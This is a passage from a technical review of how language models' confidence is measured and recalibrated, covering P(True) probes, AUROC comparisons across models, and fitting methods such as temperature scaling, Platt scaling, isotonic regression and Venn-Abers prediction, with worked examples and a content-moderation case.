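| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | GPT-4.1 | Wang and Stengel-Eskin | 0.644 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Claims in biographies | Qwen3-8B | Wang and Stengel-Eskin | 0.625 | – | 0.771 |
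| TableBench (data tables) | Llama-3.3-70B | Voss | 0.624 | – | 0.854 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | Qwen3-1.7B | Sakai and colleagues | 0.472 | – | 0.705 |
| TruthfulQA | TinyLlama-1.1B | Phalod | 0.363 | 0.503 | – |

P(True) is about as good as the other signals or better in the top five rows, and worse in every row below them, often by a wide margin. The other signals vary less, so they are the safer choice when nobody has tested P(True) on the same model and type of question. In Phalod's rows, the comparison with the answer's own probability is slightly inexact, because the answers selected using that probability are not always the ones P(True) was applied to.

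The difference between a good and a mediocre AUROC is large in practice. Qwen2.5-7B got 39.8% of the ARC-Challenge questions wrong, but among the half of its answers with the highest P(True), only 12.1% were wrong. On TruthfulQA, the same selection reduced the error rate only from 47.1% to 35.1%.

Verbalized confidence did worse than P(True) in Xia and colleagues' averages, scoring 0.64 on SciQ and 0.66 on PopQA. Voss found the reverse for four of five large models on TableBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest gap, with 0.756 for verbalized confidence and 0.423 for P(True). It also had by far the lowest ECE for P(True) of the five, so choosing a model by calibration alone would have meant choosing the one whose P(True) scores ranked its answers worst. Voss obtained P(True) by asking "Is your answer correct?" in a second turn and describes the result as a self-assessed probability, so it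 may not exactly match a token-level reading.

Agreement between samples has a weakness too, because it cannot expose a mistake that the model makes every time. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on the same 99 TriviaQA questions. Agreement with three additional samples had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Claude. When each model was instead shown its answer and asked to write down the probability that it was true, the AUROCs were 0.920 and 0.959. The paper calls this probability P(True), but it is a verbalized confidence. DeepSeek made only nine errors and Claude eight, so the AUROCs are imprecise. But all three additional samples repeated the error in four of DeepSeek's nine cases and two of Claude's eight.

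Agreement among sampled answers can also be low when a problem has many correct answers. Kadavath and colleagues measured how much a model's sampled answers varied and used this to predict whether it could solve a problem. On programming problems, the predictions got worse as the models got larger, because the larger models wrote many different programs that worked.

Classifiers trained on activations can do better than P(True). In Xia and colleagues' comparison, a classifier that used the activations at the end of the answer had an AUROC of 0.75 on SciQ and 0.88 on PopQA.

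### What explains the differences?

**Larger models** within a family are better at separating right answers from wrong ones with P(True). Phalod found that AUROC on ARC-Challenge rose from 0.765 for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 0.886 for Qwen2.5-7B, while the AUROC of a score based on the average probability of the answer's tokens stayed at about 0.56. Cao and colleagues found that AUROC on TriviaQA rose steadily from 0.832 to 0.890 as Qwen2.5 grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters. Size predicts little across families. Gemma-3-27B reached 0.789 on the same TriviaQA questions, less than Qwen2.5-7B.

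Training probably accounts for much of the crowding near 1. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on multiple-choice questions and measured the probability of each answer letter. After instruction tuning, many models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all the probability on one letter, whether or not it was right. Among models trained to reason at length, gpt-oss and Magistral showed the same concentration, but DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities more spread out. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 also considered several options in their written reasoning, while gpt-oss and Magistral settled on one early. The developers have not published enough about their training for anyone to identify the cause.

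The same study also ran P(True) on long scientific answers, using only instruction-tuned and reasoning models. The whole benchmark covers 685,000 responses, averaging 286 to 2,403 tokens depending on the dataset. P(True) scores clustered near 1 and showed no meaningful relation to correctness in the calibration plots, while agreement on the final answer remained well calibrated.

This is strong evidence against treating P(True) as a probability for such answers, but weaker evidence about ranking. The study's summary measure is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, with every non-empty bin weighted equally. If almost all readings fall into the top bin, the other bins contain few answers and their accuracies are noisy. The measure also leaves out differences within the top bin, such as 0.95 versus 0.999, which could still help rank those answers.

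P(True) can work poorly even without instruction tuning. Cao and colleagues used the base version of Gemma-3-12B, and it had the lowest P(True) results of their seven models. Training a model directly on self-assessment can also improve the probe. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know (2026)* measured the probability of "Yes" against "No" when models assessed their answers. The original models ranked their answers only weakly better than chance, and the trained versions all reached an AUROC of about 0.75.

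Phalod reports an AUROC of 0.463 on ARC-Challenge and 0.494 on TruthfulQA for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, a small model trained on the output of a reasoning model. These low scores may not mean that reasoning training harms the probe, because the experiment did not let the model reason. It got only 27.8% of the ARC-Challenge questions right, barely above the roughly 25% expected from guessing. If a model's right answers are mostly lucky guesses, P(True) has little to detect.

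The lack of examples in the prompt probably doesn't explain the low AUROCs. In Kadavath and colleagues' experiments, examples from the task mainly improved calibration, so leaving them out should hurt calibration more than the ranking of answers, which AUROC measures.

**The type of question** makes a large difference, even for the same model. Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 0.886 on ARC-Challenge to 0.667 on TruthfulQA, and Qwen3-8B from 0.817 on trivia to 0.625 on claims in biographies. All seven of Cao and colleagues' models did worse on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA, by 0.09 to 0.14. Phalod suggests that P(True) may fall when a model's reasoning is shaky but not when the model repeats a popular falsehood. That would fit TinyLlama's AUROC of 0.363 on TruthfulQA, where the wrong options are common misconceptions. But ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA differ in other ways, and Phalod does not present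 this explanation as proven.

Sakai and colleagues' result shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. They used Qwen3-1.7B, a small model whose training included reinforcement learning, on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, which have up to ten options each. For each question, they sampled 128 answers with written reasoning and divided them into 16 groups of eight, for a total of 192,512 groups. The AUROC of P(True) was 0.472. In the quarter with the highest P(True) readings, 32.1% of the answers were right, compared with 35.4% overall.

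Sakai and colleagues blame the combination of a small model and a sampling temperature of 1.5, which makes unlikely words much more common. They think the model produced wrong answers that sounded confident and then judged them correct. They regard the result as specific to this model and setting. Wang and Stengel-Eskin's figure of 0.720 for Qwen3-1.7B on TriviaQA supports that caution, because it means neither the model's size nor its training is enough to push P(True) below chance. The temperature, the harder questions and the written reasoning remain possible causes, and neither study varied them one at a time.

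Even in this setting, P(True) was somewhat useful when averaged over the eight answers in a group, which raised the AUROC to 0.614. Averaging can rank answers correctly where single readings fail if wrong answers usually score slightly higher than right ones but occasionally score far lower, because an average reflects the size of these differences and the AUROC of single readings does not. Agreement within the same groups had a higher AUROC, 0.705, and needed no true/false prompt.

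## How is the correcting temperature fitted?

Readings can rank claims well and still be much too extreme as probabilities, as Qwen3-8B's were on TriviaQA. Temperature scaling corrects the scale by dividing every log-odds value by one positive number, the temperature T, before turning it back into a probability:

corrected P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T))

A T above 1 moves all readings towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1. With T = 2, Canberra's log-odds of 2.0 become 1.0, and its P(True) falls from 0.88 to 0.73. Raising both labels' probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them so they add up to 1 gives the same result.

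Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same parameter to test whether probabilities for yes/no outcomes were calibrated. Guo and colleagues introduced it for neural networks in 2017. Fitting a single temperature reduced the ECE of one of their image classifiers from 16.5% to 1.3%. In their test most similar to a true/false probe, which classified film reviews as positive or negative, the ECE fell from 6.6% to 1.8%.

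### Fitting by likelihood

The fit needs claims with known answers. Let y be 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and let p be the corrected P(True). The standard method chooses the T that minimises the negative log-likelihood, or NLL:

NLL = −(1/n) × sum over claims of [ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

The NLL for each claim is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right label. A P(True) of 0.98 gives an NLL of 0.02 if the claim is true and 3.9 if it is false. For a group of claims with the same P(True), the average NLL is lowest when that probability equals the share of the claims that are true. The Brier score has the same property.

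The minimum is easier to find in terms of β = 1/T. For one claim, the cost simplifies to

cost = ln(1 + exp(βz)) − yβz

and differentiating with respect to β once and then again gives

slope = z(p − y)

curvature = z² p(1 − p)

The curvature is never negative, so the NLL is convex in 1/T. Unless every reading is exactly 0.5, it has at most one minimum, and a search cannot get stuck in the wrong place. (As a function of T itself, the NLL is not convex, because it flattens out at large T, but the minimum is the same.) At the minimum, the slopes of all the claims cancel:

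sum over claims of z(p − y) = 0

At the fitted T, the log-odds of the true claims add up to the total expected if the corrected probabilities were right. Each claim's error counts in proportion to its log-odds, so claims with extreme log-odds have the most influence on T, and a claim with z = 0 has none.

Almost any numerical method can find this point. Guo and colleagues needed about ten steps of a standard solver. *Lev-3B* (2026), which describes a small model for classifying computer logs, tries 121 values of T between 0.25 and 4. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a benchmark of language models on altered French texts, searches from 0.05 to 200 and then refines the best value. If the best T lies at the edge of the range, either the range is too narrow or no finite T fits.

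### A fit by hand

Suppose 100 claims have readings with log-odds of +4 for 50 claims and −4 for the other 50. The model is then 98.2% confident in the label it favours for each claim. If that label is right for only 80% of the claims in each group, 40 of the claims at +4 are true and 10 of those at −4 are.

Let c be the corrected confidence in the favoured label. The claims at +4 contribute 4 × (50c − 40) to the sum. At −4 the corrected P(True) is 1 − c, so those claims contribute −4 × (50(1 − c) − 10), which is also 4 × (50c − 40). The sum is zero when c = 0.8. A probability of 0.8 has log-odds of ln 4, or 1.39, so

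4 / T = ln 4, and T = 4 / ln 4 ≈ 2.89

Other values of T give worse results:

| T | Confidence in the favoured label | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 98.2% | 0.818 | 0.182 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.527 | 0.081 |
| 2.89 | 80.0% | 0.500 | 0 |
| 4 | 73.1% | 0.513 | 0.069 |
| 8 | 62.2% | 0.574 | 0.178 |

Answering 0.5 to everything would give an NLL of 0.693. The uncorrected readings have a higher NLL than that, even though they give the right label more than half the probability four times out of five.

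If the favoured label had been right for all 100 claims, the NLL would keep falling as T approached 0, and the fit would make every reading completely certain. Mattei and Loureiro warn that this can easily happen by chance when the calibration set is small. With ten claims and a true accuracy of 80%, the chance of seeing no errors is 11%. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either keeping T at 1 or above or adding a small penalty to the fit. *Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) uses such a penalty, a prior distribution for T that peaks at 1 and discourages values near zero or very large ones.

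The opposite failure occurs when the readings are no better than chance. In the example, if the favoured label is right half the time or less, the NLL keeps falling as T grows and every reading approaches 0.5, so no finite T is best. A very large T can therefore mean that the readings contain no usable information.

### What the correction leaves alone

Temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking of the claims, so the AUROC stays the same. It also preserves the sign of z, so no claim's probability crosses 0.5 and accuracy at that threshold is unchanged. With three or more options, the most probable option still stays the same, but the ranking of items by confidence can change because the top option's probability depends on all the logits.

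Decisions at any other threshold can change. In the example, a rule that accepts claims with a P(True) of at least 0.9 would accept all 50 claims at +4 before the correction and none of them after it. On the corrected scale, a threshold of 0.9 requires raw log-odds of at least 2.89 × ln 9, or 6.3, which is a raw P(True) of 0.998. Someone could find the same cutoff by trial and error on labelled data without fitting T, but after the correction, a P(True) of 0.9 means roughly a 90% chance that the claim is true.

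### A constant lean, and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling cannot remove a lean towards "True". Suppose the model in the example adds 1 to all its log-odds, so the readings are +5 and −3 instead of +4 and −4. The first group needs a T of 3.61 to reach 80%, and the second needs 2.16 to reach 20%. The best single value is 3.0, which gives 84% and 27%. The average P(True) is then 55%, although only half the claims are true.

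Platt scaling adds an offset:

corrected P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b)))

Here a replaces 1/T, and setting b = 0 gives temperature scaling, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. Platt (1999) introduced the two-parameter method in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, for an older kind of classifier whose scores were not probabilities. Maximizing the likelihood fits both a and b. Fitting b adds the condition that the sum of (p − y) be zero, so the average corrected reading must equal the share of true claims. In the leaning example, a = 0.347 and b = −0.347, which is the same as subtracting 1 from z and dividing the result by 2.89. This recovers 80% and 20% exactly.

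The offset resembles Bhatt and Ivanova's correction for response bias, but it does not assume that an unbiased model's log-odds average zero on a balanced set. It keeps the ranking of claims as long as a is positive, but it moves the 50% threshold, which can change the accuracy. It also makes every later reading depend on the share of true claims in the calibration set.

Temperature scaling cannot fully correct the most extreme overconfidence. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) proves that if every confidence is above 0.5 and accuracy is below 0.5, no T can reduce the ECE below the gap between 0.5 and the accuracy. Shen asked eleven small models to state their confidence in multiple-choice answers on two datasets. In 8 of the 22 model-dataset combinations, the fitted T rose to the search limit of 100. For Gemma 3 1B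 on ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. Platt scaling did this by replacing the inflated confidences with values close to the model's overall accuracy, but these values barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.516).

An offset is not always needed. On Guo and colleagues' film reviews, temperature scaling had an ECE of 1.84%, the same as a more general method that is equivalent to Platt scaling when there are two classes. The numerical fit also needs some care. *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, by Lin, Lin and Weng, gives an algorithm that avoids the numerical difficulties of Platt's original. In Khan and Misri's *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), the slope a reached nearly 80,000 when a simple solver was used on a small group of questions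 where confidence separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly.

### Isotonic regression and Venn-Abers prediction

Temperature and Platt scaling both assume that the right correction is a straight line in log-odds. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher reading should never get a lower probability. It sorts the claims by log-odds, counts true as 1 and false as 0, and merges neighbours whenever the one with the lower reading has the higher average label. If five claims, from the lowest reading to the highest, are false, true, false, true and true, the second and third are in the wrong order. They share their average, so the corrected probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

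The result is a step function, which can follow any rising curve but can also fit noise. In this example, two true claims are enough to produce a probability of 1. Isotonic regression also creates ties. In Shen's experiments, it reduced an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one. *CalArena* (2026), a large benchmark of recalibration methods, found that smooth corrections performed better overall than those based on bins. The binned methods scored well on ECE but did worse on the Brier score.

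Venn-Abers prediction runs isotonic regression twice for each new claim. The first run adds the new claim to the calibration set with the label "false", and the second adds it with the label "true". The two runs give the new claim two probabilities of being true, p0 and p1. Suppose that a sixth claim has a higher reading than the five above. Labelled false, it merges with the two true claims below it, and p0 is 2/3. Labelled true, it gets a p1 of 1. The wide gap is a useful warning that the estimate rests on very little data. Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024), in *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, combine the two with the formula

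p = p1 / (1 − p0 + p1)

which gives 0.75 here, a more sensible value than 1. As the calibration set grows, the gap shrinks, according to *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024).

*Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012) shows that the method's predictions are well calibrated if all the claims are independent draws from the same distribution. This guarantee covers only whichever of the two probabilities belongs to the claim's actual label, which is unknown when the prediction is made. It does not cover the number obtained by combining the two probabilities, or claims of a different kind.

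Giovannotti and Gammerman tested Venn-Abers prediction on the "Yes" and "No" tokens of Llama 2 7B, using questions about short passages. They set aside 2,541 labelled questions for calibration and tested on 10,156. Venn-Abers prediction had a low ECE at every temperature from 1 upwards, as expected, because isotonic regression uses only the order of the readings, which T does not change. They compared it with readings at many fixed temperatures, but not with a T fitted by likelihood. The experiment therefore shows that a badly chosen T calibrates poorly, but not how well a properly fitted one would have done.

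More flexible methods need more labels. Khan and Misri measured this on Laya, a non-chat model that chooses from a list of options. They grouped the questions by type and number of options and fitted each group separately. To cut the average ECE to less than 65% of its original value, temperature scaling needed 10 labelled items per group, Platt scaling 20 and isotonic regression 80. Platt scaling overtook temperature scaling at 40 items per group, and with up to 320 its ECE was 0.046, compared with 0.078 for temperature scaling. The exact numbers probably won't carry over to P(True), but the order is plausible because the methods that needed more labels also have more quantities to estimate. Giovannotti and Gammerman leave open how few labels Venn-Abers prediction needs.

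### Why not minimise the ECE directly?

Several recent studies choose the T with the lowest ECE. Kumaran and colleagues did so on 1,000 separate questions, and Shen did so with ten bins. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) and *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) both define temperature scaling this way. Both cite Guo and colleagues, but Guo and colleagues fitted T by likelihood and used the ECE only to judge the result.

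In the example with log-odds of ±4, the two criteria agree. They disagree once the readings vary. Suppose that half the readings are at ±4 and right 80% of the time, while the other half are at ±1 and right 70% of the time. No single T can match both groups:

| Criterion | T | Confidence at ±4 (80% right) | Confidence at ±1 (70% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 2.57 | 82.6% | 59.6% |
| ECE, ten bins | 2.89 | 80.0% | 58.6% |
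| ECE, two bins | 2.02 | 87.9% | 62.1% |

With ten bins, ECE is lowest at T = 2.89, which calibrates the ±4 group exactly. A second, shallower minimum at T = 1.18 calibrates the other group, and a search that starts in the wrong place could stop there. With two bins, ECE is zero at T = 2.02 even though one group is overconfident and the other underconfident, because each bin mixes the groups and their errors cancel. Both rows use the same data, so the difference between 2.89 and 2.02 comes entirely from the bins.

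Minimizing ECE can also select the wrong temperature when the readings are P(True). In the first example, half of the 100 claims are true. With 15 bins, the number that Guo and colleagues used, the middle bin runs from 0.467 to 0.533, and any T above 30 moves every reading into it. The average reading then matches the share of true claims, 0.5, so the ECE is zero, just as it is at the right temperature, T = 2.89. The NLL is above 0.65 at these high temperatures, compared with 0.50 at T = 2.89. Measuring confidence in the favoured label, as the studies above do, avoids this problem.

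The ECE can also have several local minima on real data. Giovannotti and Gammerman found this when they rescaled the "Yes" and "No" probabilities to add up to one and varied T. The lowest minimum was near T = 33, where log-odds of 10 become a probability of only 0.58. The low ECE may therefore come partly from readings that all lie near the overall share of "yes" answers.

The choice of bins matters more when confidence readings are crowded together. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) notes that modern models' confidences often fall into the last few bins, which determine the whole ECE. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) fitted T to several versions of calibration error and found that the T fitted to the version most similar to ECE scored best on ECE. It also found that bins with equal numbers of items ranked recalibration methods more consistently than bins of equal width.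 In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), the usual ECE identified the right recalibration method in 3 of 10 cases, while a less biased estimate did so in 7.

Despite these problems, the ECE is still useful for reporting results. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) compared it with a smoothed version on image classifiers and found that the two stayed close together. Khan and Misri tried five binning rules, and temperature scaling beat isotonic regression under all of them. The advantage of fitting by ECE is that a few wrong labels do less damage. A mislabelled claim at z = 12 counts like any other in the ECE, whereas under likelihood it pulls on T twelve times as hard as an equally wrong claim at z = 1. But checking the labels of the most confident errors by hand is easier than defending a particular choice of bins.

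Fitting by likelihood does not guarantee calibration either. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) explains that a predictor is well calibrated when no further adjustment of its outputs would lower the loss. Fitting T ensures only that rescaling the log-odds further would not lower it, so the probabilities can still be biased toward "true" or "false", or the log-odds can still need a nonlinear correction.

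### The other temperature

The sampling temperature that users set when generating text uses the same formula but has a different purpose. It divides the logits of the whole vocabulary before the program picks each token, and people choose its value, without labelled data, to make the text more or less varied. The correcting temperature applies to two labels after the model has run, and its value is fitted to labelled data.

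The sampling temperature affects the correcting temperature when an experimenter estimates P(True) by counting sampled replies. At a sampling temperature S, the share of "True" among the two labels reflects log-odds of z/S instead of z. With S = 0.5, Canberra's log-odds of 2.0 would appear as 4.0, or a P(True) of 98%. A correcting temperature fitted to such counts would have to be twice as large as one fitted at S = 1, so it would be wrong for readings taken at S = 1.

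### A short recipe

1. Fix the prompt and the labels, and save the log-odds without rounding. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes a system that rounds to two decimals and gives one option exactly 1.00 in about three-quarters of its answers. The log-odds are then infinite, and no T can change them. Even with four decimals, Khan and Misri's fitted T for one group varied from 2.25 to 4.20, depending on what they put in place of the zeros.

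2. Divide the labelled questions into a calibration set and a test set. Claims about the same question belong on the same side, or the test will look too easy.

3. Fit T by likelihood on the calibration set, and fit Platt scaling as well. If the offset is clearly different from zero, keep it.

4. Draw a new calibration set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, and fit T again. Repeat this a few hundred times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the values.

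5. Apply the correction to the test set once. Report the NLL or Brier score and the ECE before and after, along with the binning rule. The AUROC should be identical for temperature scaling, so any change points to a mistake or to rounding.

When labels are scarce, five-fold cross-fitting can replace the single split. It corrects each fifth of the data with a fit on the other four. Evaluating a correction on the same items used to fit it is most dangerous for flexible methods. Khan and Misri's isotonic fits had an ECE of 0.000 on the items used to fit them and 0.108 on the others, while for temperature scaling the two figures were nearly equal.

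The resampling in step 4 often shows that T is less certain than it looks. For log-odds fitted by likelihood, the standard error of 1/T is approximately

standard error = 1 / √( sum over claims of z² p(1 − p) )

In the example with 100 claims, this is 1/16, so a 95% interval for T runs from about 2.1 to 4.5. A corrected confidence of 80% could therefore be from 71% to 87%. With 1,000 claims, the interval for T narrows to between 2.6 and 3.2.

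## When does one temperature suffice, and when does it fail?

One temperature is enough when a model's log-odds are too large by roughly the same factor everywhere. Training on human feedback often causes this kind of error, and in several experiments a single T corrected most of it. A temperature cannot remove a bias towards one label, and the T that suits one task, prompt or model version may not suit another.

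### Why the readings become too extreme

A chat model first learns to predict the next token in existing text. The loss at this stage is the negative log-likelihood, which favours calibrated probabilities. If "True" is the right continuation 70% of the time, the model minimises its expected loss by giving "True" a probability of 0.7.

Developers then often apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to give replies that people rate highly. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) explains that this encourages the model to put as much probability as possible on the most likely answer. Suppose a statement has a 70% chance of being true, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A model that replies "True" with probability p then earns 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 1.

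Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model, so the probabilities stop short of 1. If the original model was calibrated, q is the chance that a claim is true and w is the weight of the penalty, the log-odds that best balance reward and penalty are

z = ln( q / (1 − q) ) + (2q − 1) / w

The first term is the calibrated log-odds and the second is what the training adds. With w = 0.1, a T of 5.5 undoes most of the damage:

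| Chance that the claim is true | P(True) after training | P(True) with T = 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 91.7% | 60.8% |
| 70% | 99.2% | 70.7% |
| 80% | 99.94% | 79.3% |
| 90% | 99.996% | 86.5% |
| 99% | 99.99994% | 93.2% |

The calculation simplifies real training, but it shows why a single temperature can work well over most of the probability range and still leave the highest probabilities too low.

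The first evidence came from a brief experiment in 2022. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model they had trained with RLHF looked badly calibrated on three sets of questions, and that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on all three. With two labels, that temperature lowers a confidence of 98% to 83%. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature could correct.

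Tian and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a year later. These models did not reveal token probabilities, so the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common one. They also had the models write down four guesses with a probability for each, and used the highest. These are the ECEs before and after temperature scaling:

| Model and questions | Sampled, before | Sampled, after | Stated, before | Stated, after |
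|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.144 | 0.096 | 0.047 | 0.073 |
| GPT-3.5, SciQ | 0.259 | 0.196 | 0.070 | 0.056 |
| GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | 0.442 | 0.328 | 0.199 | 0.462 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.221 | 0.173 | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.441 | 0.330 | 0.198 | 0.135 |

Scaling improved the sampled confidence in every row, but it remained worse than the unscaled stated confidence. Scaling made the stated confidence worse in two rows. This can happen because Tian and colleagues fitted T by likelihood, which does not guarantee a lower ECE.

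They also ran a true/false probe on GPT-3.5, again by sampling. All twelve figures in its row of the results match those for one of the stated-confidence methods. At least one of the two rows is probably a mistake, so these figures are weak evidence about P(True).

### A test on content moderation

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) provides a more direct test, using token probabilities from six open chat models. The models judged about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. Option (A) was to flag the text and option (B) was to leave it alone. Hu computed the log-odds from the two options' probabilities, as for P(True). For each model, Hu fitted one T by likelihood on half of the pooled texts and measured the ECE on the other half, repeating this for 20 random splits.

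| Model | Accuracy | Fitted T | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 |

All six models were overconfident, and scaling reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Before scaling, every model's NLL was above 0.693, the value from answering 0.5 to everything.

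In Hu's experiment, stated confidence was better calibrated than unscaled token confidence for all six models, as Tian and colleagues also found. But scaled token confidence had a lower ECE than stated confidence for every model except OLMo, and token confidence also ranked the errors better for all six. So token probabilities are usually the better choice when there are labels to fit T, but asking the model to state its confidence may be better when there are none. Applying temperature scaling to the stated confidence as well might have narrowed the gap, but Hu did not do this.

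The two halves of the data came from the same seven benchmarks and had the same share of harmful texts. The experiment therefore shows that a fitted T works on new items of the same kind, but does not test it on other kinds.

### Can scaling help once the readings are saturated?

No rescaling can restore a lost ranking, but saturated readings, which crowd together near 0 and 1, can still be in a useful order. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* concludes, more pessimistically, that a model whose confidence has collapsed to the extremes can no longer separate right answers from wrong ones, and that neither temperature nor Platt scaling can restore that ability.

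Qwen2.5-7B shows this in Hu's data. At T = 8.1, a corrected confidence of 80% corresponds to a raw probability of about 0.99999, and 90% to 0.99999998. These raw probabilities would look the same on a histogram. Yet if a person reviewed the half of the texts on which the model was least confident, the error rate on the other half would be 8.4%, compared with 20.5% over all the texts.

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, found the same with Qwen3-1.7B on 600 multiple-choice questions. The model's confidence was at least 0.999999 on 283 of them, but no two questions had the same log-probability. The AUROC was 0.711, and a temperature of about 10.5 lowered the ECE from 0.391 to 0.074 on held-out questions.

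The ranking may really have been lost in *Semantic Calibration*, because its answers were long and scientific, while Hu and Sumit and colleagues used short texts and multiple-choice questions. *Semantic Calibration* did not judge the methods by AUROC, but computing it from unrounded log-odds on labelled items would show whether the ranking survived. Scaling can help if the AUROC is clearly above 0.5, however extreme the readings are, but if it is close to 0.5, there is no ranking to recover.

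Separately, rounding can destroy the ranking of the model's confidences even when its log-odds preserve it. Rounding to two decimals turns every probability of 0.995 or more into 1.00. For Qwen2.5-7B in the moderation test, that would merge all corrected confidences above 66%, and rounding to four decimals would merge all those above 77%. Even a standard 32-bit floating-point number cannot store 0.99999998 and rounds it to exactly 1.

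Some providers round the confidence scores before returning them, as with Jev, the commercial model in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*. One can still measure how often the answers scored 1.00 are right and use that share as the confidence for all of them, but one can't use the rounded scores to distinguish between those answers.

### A lean towards one label

Llama-3.1-8B had by far the highest ECE after scaling in Hu's test. It flagged 85% of the harmless texts and missed only 8% of the harmful ones. With equal numbers of each, it was right about 52% of the time when it flagged a text and about 66% when it did not.

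Scaling changes none of these judgments, so the model still flags 85% of the harmless texts. The raw readings were almost perfectly calibrated on the harmful texts (ECE 0.030) and extremely overconfident on the harmless ones (ECE 0.730). The same T softens both sets of readings, giving an ECE of 0.118. Llama would get a lower ECE, 0.036, with a confidence of 0.5 on every text, but this would remove all information about which judgments to trust.

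Much of the lean came from the format. When Hu switched which letter labeled which option, Llama's false-alarm rate fell from 97% to 33% on XSTest, a benchmark whose harmless prompts sound dangerous, and from 100% to 42% on Ethics, a set of everyday moral judgments. Averaging over both orders before fitting T would cancel that part of the lean, and the offset in Platt scaling could remove the rest.

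The offset also depends on the prompt. Rewording the instruction without changing the letters lowered Llama's false-alarm rate on XSTest from 97% to 49%. Swapping the letters reversed Gemma-2-9B's lean on Ethics, lowering false alarms from 26% to 4% and raising misses from 6% to 46%. An offset fitted with one order of the letters would make the lean worse with the other order.

Venn-Abers prediction can also correct a lean toward one answer. This may partly explain why it beat fixed temperatures in Giovannotti and Gammerman's test on Llama 2, where its advantage held for several choices of label tokens.

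### A different share of true claims

Even a perfect fit becomes wrong if the share of true claims changes. In Hu's data half of the texts are harmful, but on a real platform the share might be 5%. Bayes' rule gives the necessary change in log-odds:

new log-odds = z / T + ln( odds in use / odds in calibration )

The odds that a text is harmful are 1 to 1 in the calibration data and 1 to 19 on the platform. A text with a corrected probability of 80% has odds of 4 to 1. Adjusting for the platform's odds divides this by 19, giving odds of 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%. Without the adjustment, a moderator would expect 80 harmful texts among 100 such texts and find about 17.

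This correction subtracts the same amount, 2.94, from the log-odds of every text, which an offset can do and no temperature can. If the new share of harmful texts is known, the offset needs no new labelled examples. The formula assumes that harmful texts on the platform resemble those in the calibration data, and that harmless texts do too. If harmful posts on the platform are more subtle, the readings will change and the adjustment will be wrong.

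When a model judges its own answers, the share of true claims is its accuracy, so moving from hard questions to easy ones changes this share as well as the task. If half the answers were right in the calibration data and 90% are right in use, a corrected reading of 0.5 should become 0.9, provided that the distribution of readings among right answers, and among wrong ones, stays the same.

### A different task, prompt or language

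A model's log-odds do not always shrink in proportion when a task gets harder, so the T that fits one task may be far off on another. OLMo-2-7B's raw readings had an ECE of 0.446 on BeaverTails and 0.039 on Aegis, two of Hu's seven benchmarks. The model was right about half the time on BeaverTails, but its average confidence was roughly 94%. On Aegis it was right about 69% of the time, and its confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

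The T of 2.7 fitted to all seven benchmarks together suits neither BeaverTails nor Aegis. It would lower a confidence of 94% to about 74%, which is still much too high for BeaverTails, and a confidence of 69% to 57%, which is too low for Aegis. Such errors can cancel in the pooled ECE, so it helps to report each task separately.

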